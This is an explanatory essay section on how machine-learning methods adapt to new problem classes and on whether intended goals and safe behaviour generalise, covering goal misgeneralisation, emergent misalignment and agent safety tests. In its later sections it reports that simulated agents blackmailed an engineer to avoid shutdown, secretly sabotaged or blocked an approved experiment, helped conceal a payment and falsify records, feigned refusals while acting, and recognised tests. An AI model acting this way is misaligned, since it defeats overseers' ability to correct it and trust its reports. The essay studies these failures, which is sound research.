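MAML's advantage also depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones. Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues (2019) trained models on general photographs and tested them on bird species, with five examples of each. MAML scored 51.3%, while a network trained in the ordinary way, with a newly trained final layer, scored 65.6%. In the same year, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues found that most of MAML's success came from features it had learned before the test rather than from fast learning during it. These results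 support using MAML for tasks closely related to the training tasks, somewhere between levels one and two, but count against using it as a general method for level two.

### Weights that keep changing

In continual learning, a system keeps the changes from earlier training instead of being reset. If the ambulance program learned to dispatch repair crews this way, it could build on that training next month. But it might also lose its skill with ambulances, because training on repair records changes weights that both jobs use and doesn't penalise bad choices of ambulance. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

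The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old records with the new. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) updated language models with new text and found that mixing in 5% old text was enough when both were English, while they used 25% when the new text was German. With a suitable schedule for the size of the updates, the models did about as well as models trained from scratch on all the text, with much less computation. But replay requires developers to keep the old data, which medical privacy rules may not allow. Some test-time training systems also use replay. The one in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) adds 10,000 other puzzles to 12,000 practice puzzles made from the test set, which is meant to keep the update from changing the model too much.

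A network that keeps training can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy was as high as 89% on an early task but fell to 77% by the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Over time, many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input and its weights had grown large, so further training changed its behaviour less. The team kept the network learning with a method called continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. Resetting units doesn't protect old knowledge, so a system that must also remember earlier tasks needs replay or something similar.

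Another difficulty is that deployed models rarely get tidy training examples. SEAL, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), has a language model write its own. The model reads a passage and writes implications and restatements of it. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on this text, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the texts that led to better answers, so the model gets better at writing material it can learn from.

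| What the model trained on | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 |
| The passage and its own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 |
| The passage and its own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 |

With SEAL, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write slightly better lessons for itself than a much larger model wrote for it. Testing each candidate text took 30 to 45 seconds. SEAL did not solve forgetting, because the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it learned later ones. It also needed questions with known answers to train on. The test used more passages of the same kind, so the result supports only level one.

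Some products already use a narrower kind of frequent update. In September 2025, Cursor described a code-completion model that it retrained several times a day on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Every user gets the same new weights, so the model follows changes in what programmers generally want but doesn't learn any one person's project.

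In 2026, most agents that learn while playing ARC-AGI-3 do so without changing their weights. Of the 14 entries for the test on ARC Prize's community list, only one mentions weights that it carries from game to game. It scored 63.1% on the public games at a cost of $4,788. The list gives no score for the same agent without those weights, so their contribution is unknown. Continual Harness instead rewrites its own instructions, memory and set of skills as it plays, and scored 20.5%. A person can read, correct or delete written notes much more easily than a weight update.

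### More varied training

Developers can also reduce the need for adaptation by training a model on more of the situations it may face. A program can generate unlimited training problems, but a model learns nothing from most of them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem several times and learns from the difference between good and bad attempts, so it learns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail.

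Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, choose problems with this in mind. For a problem that the model solves s times in n attempts, they define

regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

When the model attempts a problem eight times, the problem has a regret of 0.875 if the model solves it once, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and 0 if it always or never solves it. The problems come from a generator with settings, such as how many numbers an arithmetic puzzle contains. The method averages the regret over problems from each combination of settings, then trains the model mostly on combinations with high regret. It finds new combinations by making small random changes to these, and also tries a few completely random ones.

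On a task called DICE, this training reached a score of 71.8 after the baseline had levelled off at 33.3. Choosing the problems adds little computation because the measurements come from attempts the model makes anyway, but the long training run that produces the gain takes a lot of compute. Because the test used new settings of the same task, it shows that a model can learn to handle harder cases, but not that the skill carries over to another class of problem.

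Robotics research suggests that variety in training data matters more than quantity. Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water, and varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately. Success in new rooms with new objects rose steadily as the training data covered more rooms and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same room soon stopped helping. Four people gathered enough varied data in an afternoon for about 90% success on two tasks, though the robot had to learn each task separately.

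Jason Wei and colleagues (2021) tested language models on whole classes of task kept out of training. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups, such as translation and question answering, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-weight model to follow written instructions for some of the groups. The model did better on held-out groups as they trained it on more groups, up to seven, the most they tried. Fine-tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the held-out tasks. They suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. This may partly explain why the small planning model trained on ten domains failed in two others, though other causes are just as plausible.

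Training on varied games within one genre may improve adaptation less than it seems to. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

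### Searching for a program

Program induction searches for an explicit rule, a short program that turns every example input into its output, and then runs it on the new input. A neural network usually gives an answer without such a rule. The examples give program induction a check that ordinary prediction lacks, because a program that fails on any of them must be wrong.

Several programs may pass, so the system needs a way to choose between them. A common method is to choose the program that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the program and the corrections it needs. In the miniature puzzle, the three example outputs have nine cells in total, each in one of ten possible colours, and listing them takes about 30 bits. Suppose that "copy the row" takes 4 bits to write and "reverse the row" takes 8. Copying gets six cells wrong, and each correction takes about 6.5 bits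 to specify the cell and its colour, for a total of about 43 bits. Reversing needs no corrections, so its total is 8 bits and the system chooses it.

AlexNot, a 2026 system without a neural network, uses this principle. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe its evolutionary search, which makes many candidate programs, keeps the best and alters them. Hand-written pattern matchers for basic ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting, guide the search. Case and Danger report that AlexNot solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. They also built a version that recovers differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, which is evidence that the method can work in very different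 domains once people give it suitable building blocks for each.

AlexNot uses so little of the competition's computing time that Case and Danger could run it together with NVARC's neural solver. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC alone scored 24.03%, but on different puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference doesn't measure how much AlexNot added. The live leaderboard uses the semi-private set, while the final results use the private one (*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, 2026). A fair comparison would need NVARC's score on the semi-private set without AlexNot. ARC Prize plans to announce the final results of the 2026 competition on 4 December.

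Other evidence suggests that neural solvers and program search complement each other. Akyürek and colleagues cite a neural solver that solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that a program-searching system had solved. Test-time training raised that share to 73.5%, leaving about a quarter that only the program-searching system solved.

Language models can also write the candidate programs. In 2025, Jeremy Berman had them write the rules in English instead of computer code. Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes the procedure:

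1. The model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle, and the system scores each one on the examples.
2. If none is perfect, the model revises the best five individually.
3. If that fails too, it studies the five best together and writes five more.

This method solved 29.4% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in a run that ARC Prize checked, at about $30 per puzzle. Eric Pang's system scored 26.0% for about $4 per puzzle. It writes Python programs and saves useful ones in a library, so it can draw on them for later puzzles.

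The company Poetiq also used repeated attempts and feedback with Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. They consider such harnesses domain-specific so far, and say the approach requires a model that already knows enough about the domain and a way to check its answers. An ambulance dispatcher often can't check a decision, because nobody learns what would have happened if a different ambulance had gone.

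Hybrids can also divide the work, with a neural network recognising what is in front of it and an ordinary planner choosing the actions. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack from one peg to another. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the better of two purely neural robot models. With four blocks, which it had not seen, the hybrid succeeded in 78%, and both neural models failed every time. Marcus has argued for hybrids for many years, so he isn't a neutral reporter. The result is also unsurprising, since the number of blocks matters little to a planner that already has the puzzle's rules. The test extended a known problem and didn't require the hybrid to discover new rules.

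### World models for planning

At level three, a system has to discover the rules and then use them. One way is to learn a world model, which predicts what each action will do, and plan with it. The system acts, records what happened, fits a model to the record, tries out sequences of actions inside the model, and carries out the first part of the best one. When a prediction fails, it revises the model and plans again. Trying actions in the model first lets the system make some of its mistakes where they waste only computation, instead of in the real world, where they could harm a patient, for example.

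The model can be a neural network. DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned more than 150 tasks, from controlling simulated robots to playing video games, using the same settings. It was the first system to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It practised mostly in situations its model predicted. Because it started afresh on each task, it shows that one learning method can suit many domains but doesn't show that skills transfer between them. It also needed far more experience than a person does.

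A world model can also be a program, which a language model writes after a few moves. On ARC Prize's community list, several ARC-AGI-3 agents work this way:

| Agent | How it uses the model | Public games (%) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Tests a program of the game and hands it to a second component for planning | 100.0 | $2,986 |
| baseline1 | Writes a Python model, verifies it and plans through it | 99.0 | $400 |
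| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites and attacks the model | 78.4 | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents share and revise a model | 38.1 | $18,000 |

A related agent, Retrodict, scored 99.9% for $654. Before acting on a theory about the rules, it checks that the theory reproduces the whole recorded history of the game. If a theory gets two of 37 past moves wrong, for example, the agent rejects it. This check wouldn't always have ruled out Opus 4.7's teleporting theory, because a wrong theory can fit every move so far.

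These scores need more caution than the verified ones because the developers reported them and could study all 25 games while they worked. The wide range of scores suggests that success depends heavily on the underlying language model and the details of testing, not just on having an executable model.

GPT-6 Astra seems to do part of this work itself instead of relying on the harness. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's account of a game in which Astra kept a compact record of the level, the direction of a central hub and the length of each mechanism, and worked out which control did what. Marcus welcomes this as the kind of symbolic world model he has long recommended, and says the main open question is how robust the ability is. Outside games with exact rules, a world model would also need probabilities, and estimating them would take much more evidence.

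### Which methods have worked on new classes of problem?

The gains below come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last column shows how new the test problems were.

| Method | A measured gain | Main cost | Level | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the input | 40.9% to 50.5% on BIG-Bench Hard | Longer inputs | One and two | Varied classes, perhaps familiar from training |
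| Notes and kept reasoning | 13.3% to 38.3% on public ARC-AGI-3 games | Managing a growing record | Three | Games in a known format |
| Test-time training | 18.3% to 47.1% on ARC-AGI-1 | Seconds to minutes per puzzle | Two, or one without answers | Rules in a known format |
| Meta-learning (MAML) | 48.7% from one example each, where guessing gives 20% | Expensive training | Between one and two | Kinds of object; did badly on birds |
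| Continual learning (SEAL) | 32.7% to 47.0% on questions about a passage | 30–45 seconds per trial, and forgetting | One | Passages of the same kind |
| Generated problems | 33.3 to 71.8 on DICE | Long training run | One | Difficulty settings |
| Instruction training on many tasks | Better results as task groups increased | Fine-tuning a very large model | Two | Whole classes of task |
| Search with feedback | 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | $31 instead of $0.81 per puzzle | Two | Rules in a known format |
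| World models as programs | Up to 100% on public ARC-AGI-3 games, with no baseline | About $16 to $720 per game | Three | Possibly nothing, since developers had the games |

In the studies covered here, researchers deliberately removed whole classes of problem from the fine-tuning data only when testing instruction training. Even then, the original training text probably contained examples of those classes, such as translations and answered questions. Results on BIG-Bench Hard give some evidence that examples in the input and test-time training help across different classes of problem. For most of the other methods, the evidence comes from new cases of a class that the system or its builders already knew.

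Much of this evidence comes from ARC because its puzzles take little computing to run and are easy to mark. They also suit these methods unusually well, since rotating a puzzle gives a valid new one, a short program can express the rule, and checking a program against the examples shows at once if it is wrong. An ambulance service can't transform its own records into valid records for another city, and a dispatch rule that fits last year's calls may not fit this year's. Its engineers would probably have to begin with notes and replay, which don't depend on these properties. They would probably also have to compare any more ambitious method with an ordinary retrained model on a city that neither had seen.

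## Do intended goals and safe behaviour carry over as well as skill?

Tests of these methods measured whether a system could still do a task when the situation changed. But a system can keep its skill in a new situation and use it to do the wrong thing. Suppose an ambulance program was trained on records in which nearly all the serious emergencies happened in the old city centre. In training, keeping ambulances near the centre would have worked as well as keeping them near the people most likely to need them. If a new factory district began to have serious accidents, the program might still manage its fleet expertly but keep it near the centre.

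### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem, which they call goal misgeneralisation. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

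The reward was correct, but going right earned the same points as going to the coin in every training level, so it worked as a shortcut.

The share of coins collected overstates how well the agent pursued the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. But a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, because a player heading for the end of the level often runs into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at staying alive.

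More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around that corner wasn't enough, and the mouse kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. A few examples that clearly separate the intended goal from the wrong one may therefore help more than many that barely do.

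It can be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the end wall, so the team made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to go right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

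### How a wrong goal differs from a loss of skill

To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of what a system does. One treats it as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other as a device that responds without one. A system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

p(behaviour | agent with a goal) > p(behaviour | device without a goal)

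They calculated this probability for a small grid of squares. A system that reliably went to where its target had been in training had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved had a 6.7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from the behaviour itself.

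Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little more tuning would be enough for it to succeed. Their definition doesn't require the system to want anything or contain an explicit goal.

In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though its input included them. Its skill made the outcome worse, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

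The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for each number before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, the model replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask a question first, even when no numbers were unknown.

### When narrow training spreads too far

In CoinRun, the intended behaviour didn't extend far enough beyond the training levels. Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour in unrelated situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour, especially harmful behaviour, that conflicts with what developers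 intend.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* collects experts' comments on the study, which *Nature* later published. It reports that about 20% of answers to a small set of harmless questions were misaligned, rising to about 50% for more capable models, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The effect was stronger when a question's format resembled the training data. One expert notes that such a model may still refuse openly harmful requests, so a test using only those requests could miss the problem.

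According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), control models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did those trained on insecure code presented as educational. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and it apparently mattered that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not the correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on o3-mini,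 a reasoning model. However, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

The original result doesn't hold equally for all models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the same domain as the training data. For each kind, they calculated

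shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 10% of its answers before training and 55% afterwards, the shift is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Shifts were near zero after training on good answers to the same prompts. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, although it increased discrimination.

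These figures come from one training run for each combination of model and dataset. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B may look resistant partly because the training method could change only some of its internal connections.

### Why would insecure code affect other answers?

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already contains representations of malicious characters, learned from its original training text, and that the narrow training strengthens them. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most important one, which they call a toxic persona, made the original GPT-4o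 give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

Later work both supports and complicates this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating some of these can restore good behaviour.

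None of this explains why training doesn't produce a model that is malicious only when writing code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, part of the reason may be that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "be malicious" is simpler than "be malicious when writing code, and helpful otherwise".

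Researchers also disagree about how easily the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a model trained on risky financial advice recover after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Their model and data were different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that a superficial difference between datasets can look like a change in a model's values.

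### From good answers to good actions

Developers have long trained models to behave well in conversation. An agent that can send emails, edit files and run programs faces different choices, which its safety training may not have covered.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training meant to prevent harm consisted of chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. But in fictional scenarios where Claude 4 acted as an agent, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether other parts of its training had encouraged this, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. In situations the safety training didn't cover, the model apparently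 fell back on descriptions of AI systems in its original training text, many of them probably from science fiction.

What a model writes can also differ from what it does. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models working as chatbots with models that had tools. In some cases, the models wrote what looked like a refusal but attempted the prohibited action anyway, so a test that checked only the text would record some failures as successes. The paper therefore separates unsafe advice, blocked attempts at prohibited actions, and actions that took effect.

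An agent has to do its authorised work as well as avoid harm, so it can't simply refuse everything. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark of 2,787 task families, found no system that consistently combined strong performance on authorised work with reliable blocking of hidden harm. Adding a component that adjusts agents' reasoning raised the completion of authorised work in all ten setups tested, and eight of them blocked hidden harm at least as well as before.

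In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in longer simulations. In one scenario, the agent works in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment that its managers approved. The researchers ran it 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 runs, Kimi K2.6 in one, and the other ten models in none. But nine models, including several versions of Claude and GPT, blocked or changed the work without permission and told the laboratory team about it in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs.

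Another simulation shows how an agent can go wrong gradually. GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder send investors a figure that his lawyer hadn't approved. It then drafted a reply that left out a suspicious payment to the founder, and removed the payment from a record. It refused only when he asked it to falsify board minutes. It was capable of recognising the problem earlier, because in another run it did so and refused to send the figure.

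These rates are weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted this laboratory scenario mainly by testing it on two models, so they warn against using the results to rank models. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs also included a remark that the situation might be a test. The simulations are still good evidence that capable agents can take harmful actions that their developers didn't intend.

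### Can training make good behaviour general?

A small amount of good training might improve a model in many domains, just as a small amount of bad advice can make it worse in many. OpenAI tested this idea in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model that had received the same amount of training without these conversations.

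In a stricter test, the team trained a model for good behaviour only in conversations about health. The model also improved on evaluations unrelated to health, including ones for deception and for exploiting loopholes in a task. Training that left out health and science likewise improved answers about health. Both results are what research on skills calls positive transfer to held-out domains.

The team also found that the improved model was harder to push into harmful behaviour. Later training on bad medical advice did much less damage to its behaviour outside medicine than to that of a comparison model. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the ordinary part of the training may explain some of the difference.

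Anthropic's results suggest that good behaviour carries over better when training examples explain the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an agent declining to do wrong in scenarios much like those in the test. This lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the agent's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

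The team then trained the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model had no tools in these chats and no decision of its own to make. Even so, 3 million tokens of them improved its behaviour as an agent as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Good behaviour learned in conversation can therefore carry over to action if the conversations teach the right things. Listing tools in the safety training also helped a little, even when the tools were of no use for the task.

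A toy experiment by Anthropic shows how explanations could have this effect. Researchers trained two copies of a model on documents describing different values, then fine-tuned both on identical data about cheese preferences. Each copy extended those preferences to art, transport and politics in line with the values described in its documents. The cheese data fitted both sets of values, as the CoinRun levels fitted both goals, so the documents determined which set each copy learned.

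Training on documents doesn't always work, though. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The text affected behaviour in situations similar to those it described, but the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. The text made no substantial difference in more realistic chat and agent tests. But in Anthropic's experiments, the benefits of documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The models, documents and later training all differed, so it isn't clear which caused the different results.

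There is also evidence that safety can carry over from one set of tools to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences against harmful requests using only 55 file-handling tasks, then tested them in eight other domains, including databases and online shopping. Attacks succeeded 41.0–63.4% of the time without a defence and 15.9–33.6% of the time with one of the defences. The paper's own method did better still in nearly every case. This is substantial transfer, but well short of safety in every new domain.

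The best-supported optimistic claim is that broad training can improve average behaviour well beyond the examples it used. OpenAI and Anthropic ran most of these experiments on their own models, and Kutasov and colleagues state that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't cover.

### What a safety test can and can't support

A million CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not have revealed that the agent was ignoring it. A safety test has the same limit, because its result applies to situations like those it contains. If a share s of the situations in real use are unlike anything in the test, then

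failure rate in use = (1 − s) × rate in tested situations + s × rate in new situations

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. By a standard approximation, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in situations like those tested is below 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. If 1% of real situations are of a new kind, and we don't know how the agent behaves in them, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.1% + 1% × 100%, or about 1.1%. Passing a hundred times as many tests of the same kind would lower that figure only to about 1%, because the tests would still not cover the new situations.

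A developer who claims that a system is safe must therefore give reasons to think either that s is small or that good behaviour will extend to the new situations. A high test score isn't enough by itself, particularly if the developer trained the system on scenarios similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never committed blackmail in the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios.

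Better evidence would come from scenarios that the developer kept out of training and that match real use in tools, permissions and task length. Testers would also need to report different kinds of failure separately. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley and colleagues' questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shift in at least one kind of bad behaviour differed between the two models by more than 0.20.

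Even a realistic scenario differs from real use if the model can recognise it as a test, and a model may notice this without mentioning it. Developers therefore also need to monitor agents after release and limit what they can do in situations no test has covered. An ambulance service could at first let its program only recommend which ambulance to send, leaving the decision to dispatchers, and then compare its recommendations with their decisions whenever the city changes.
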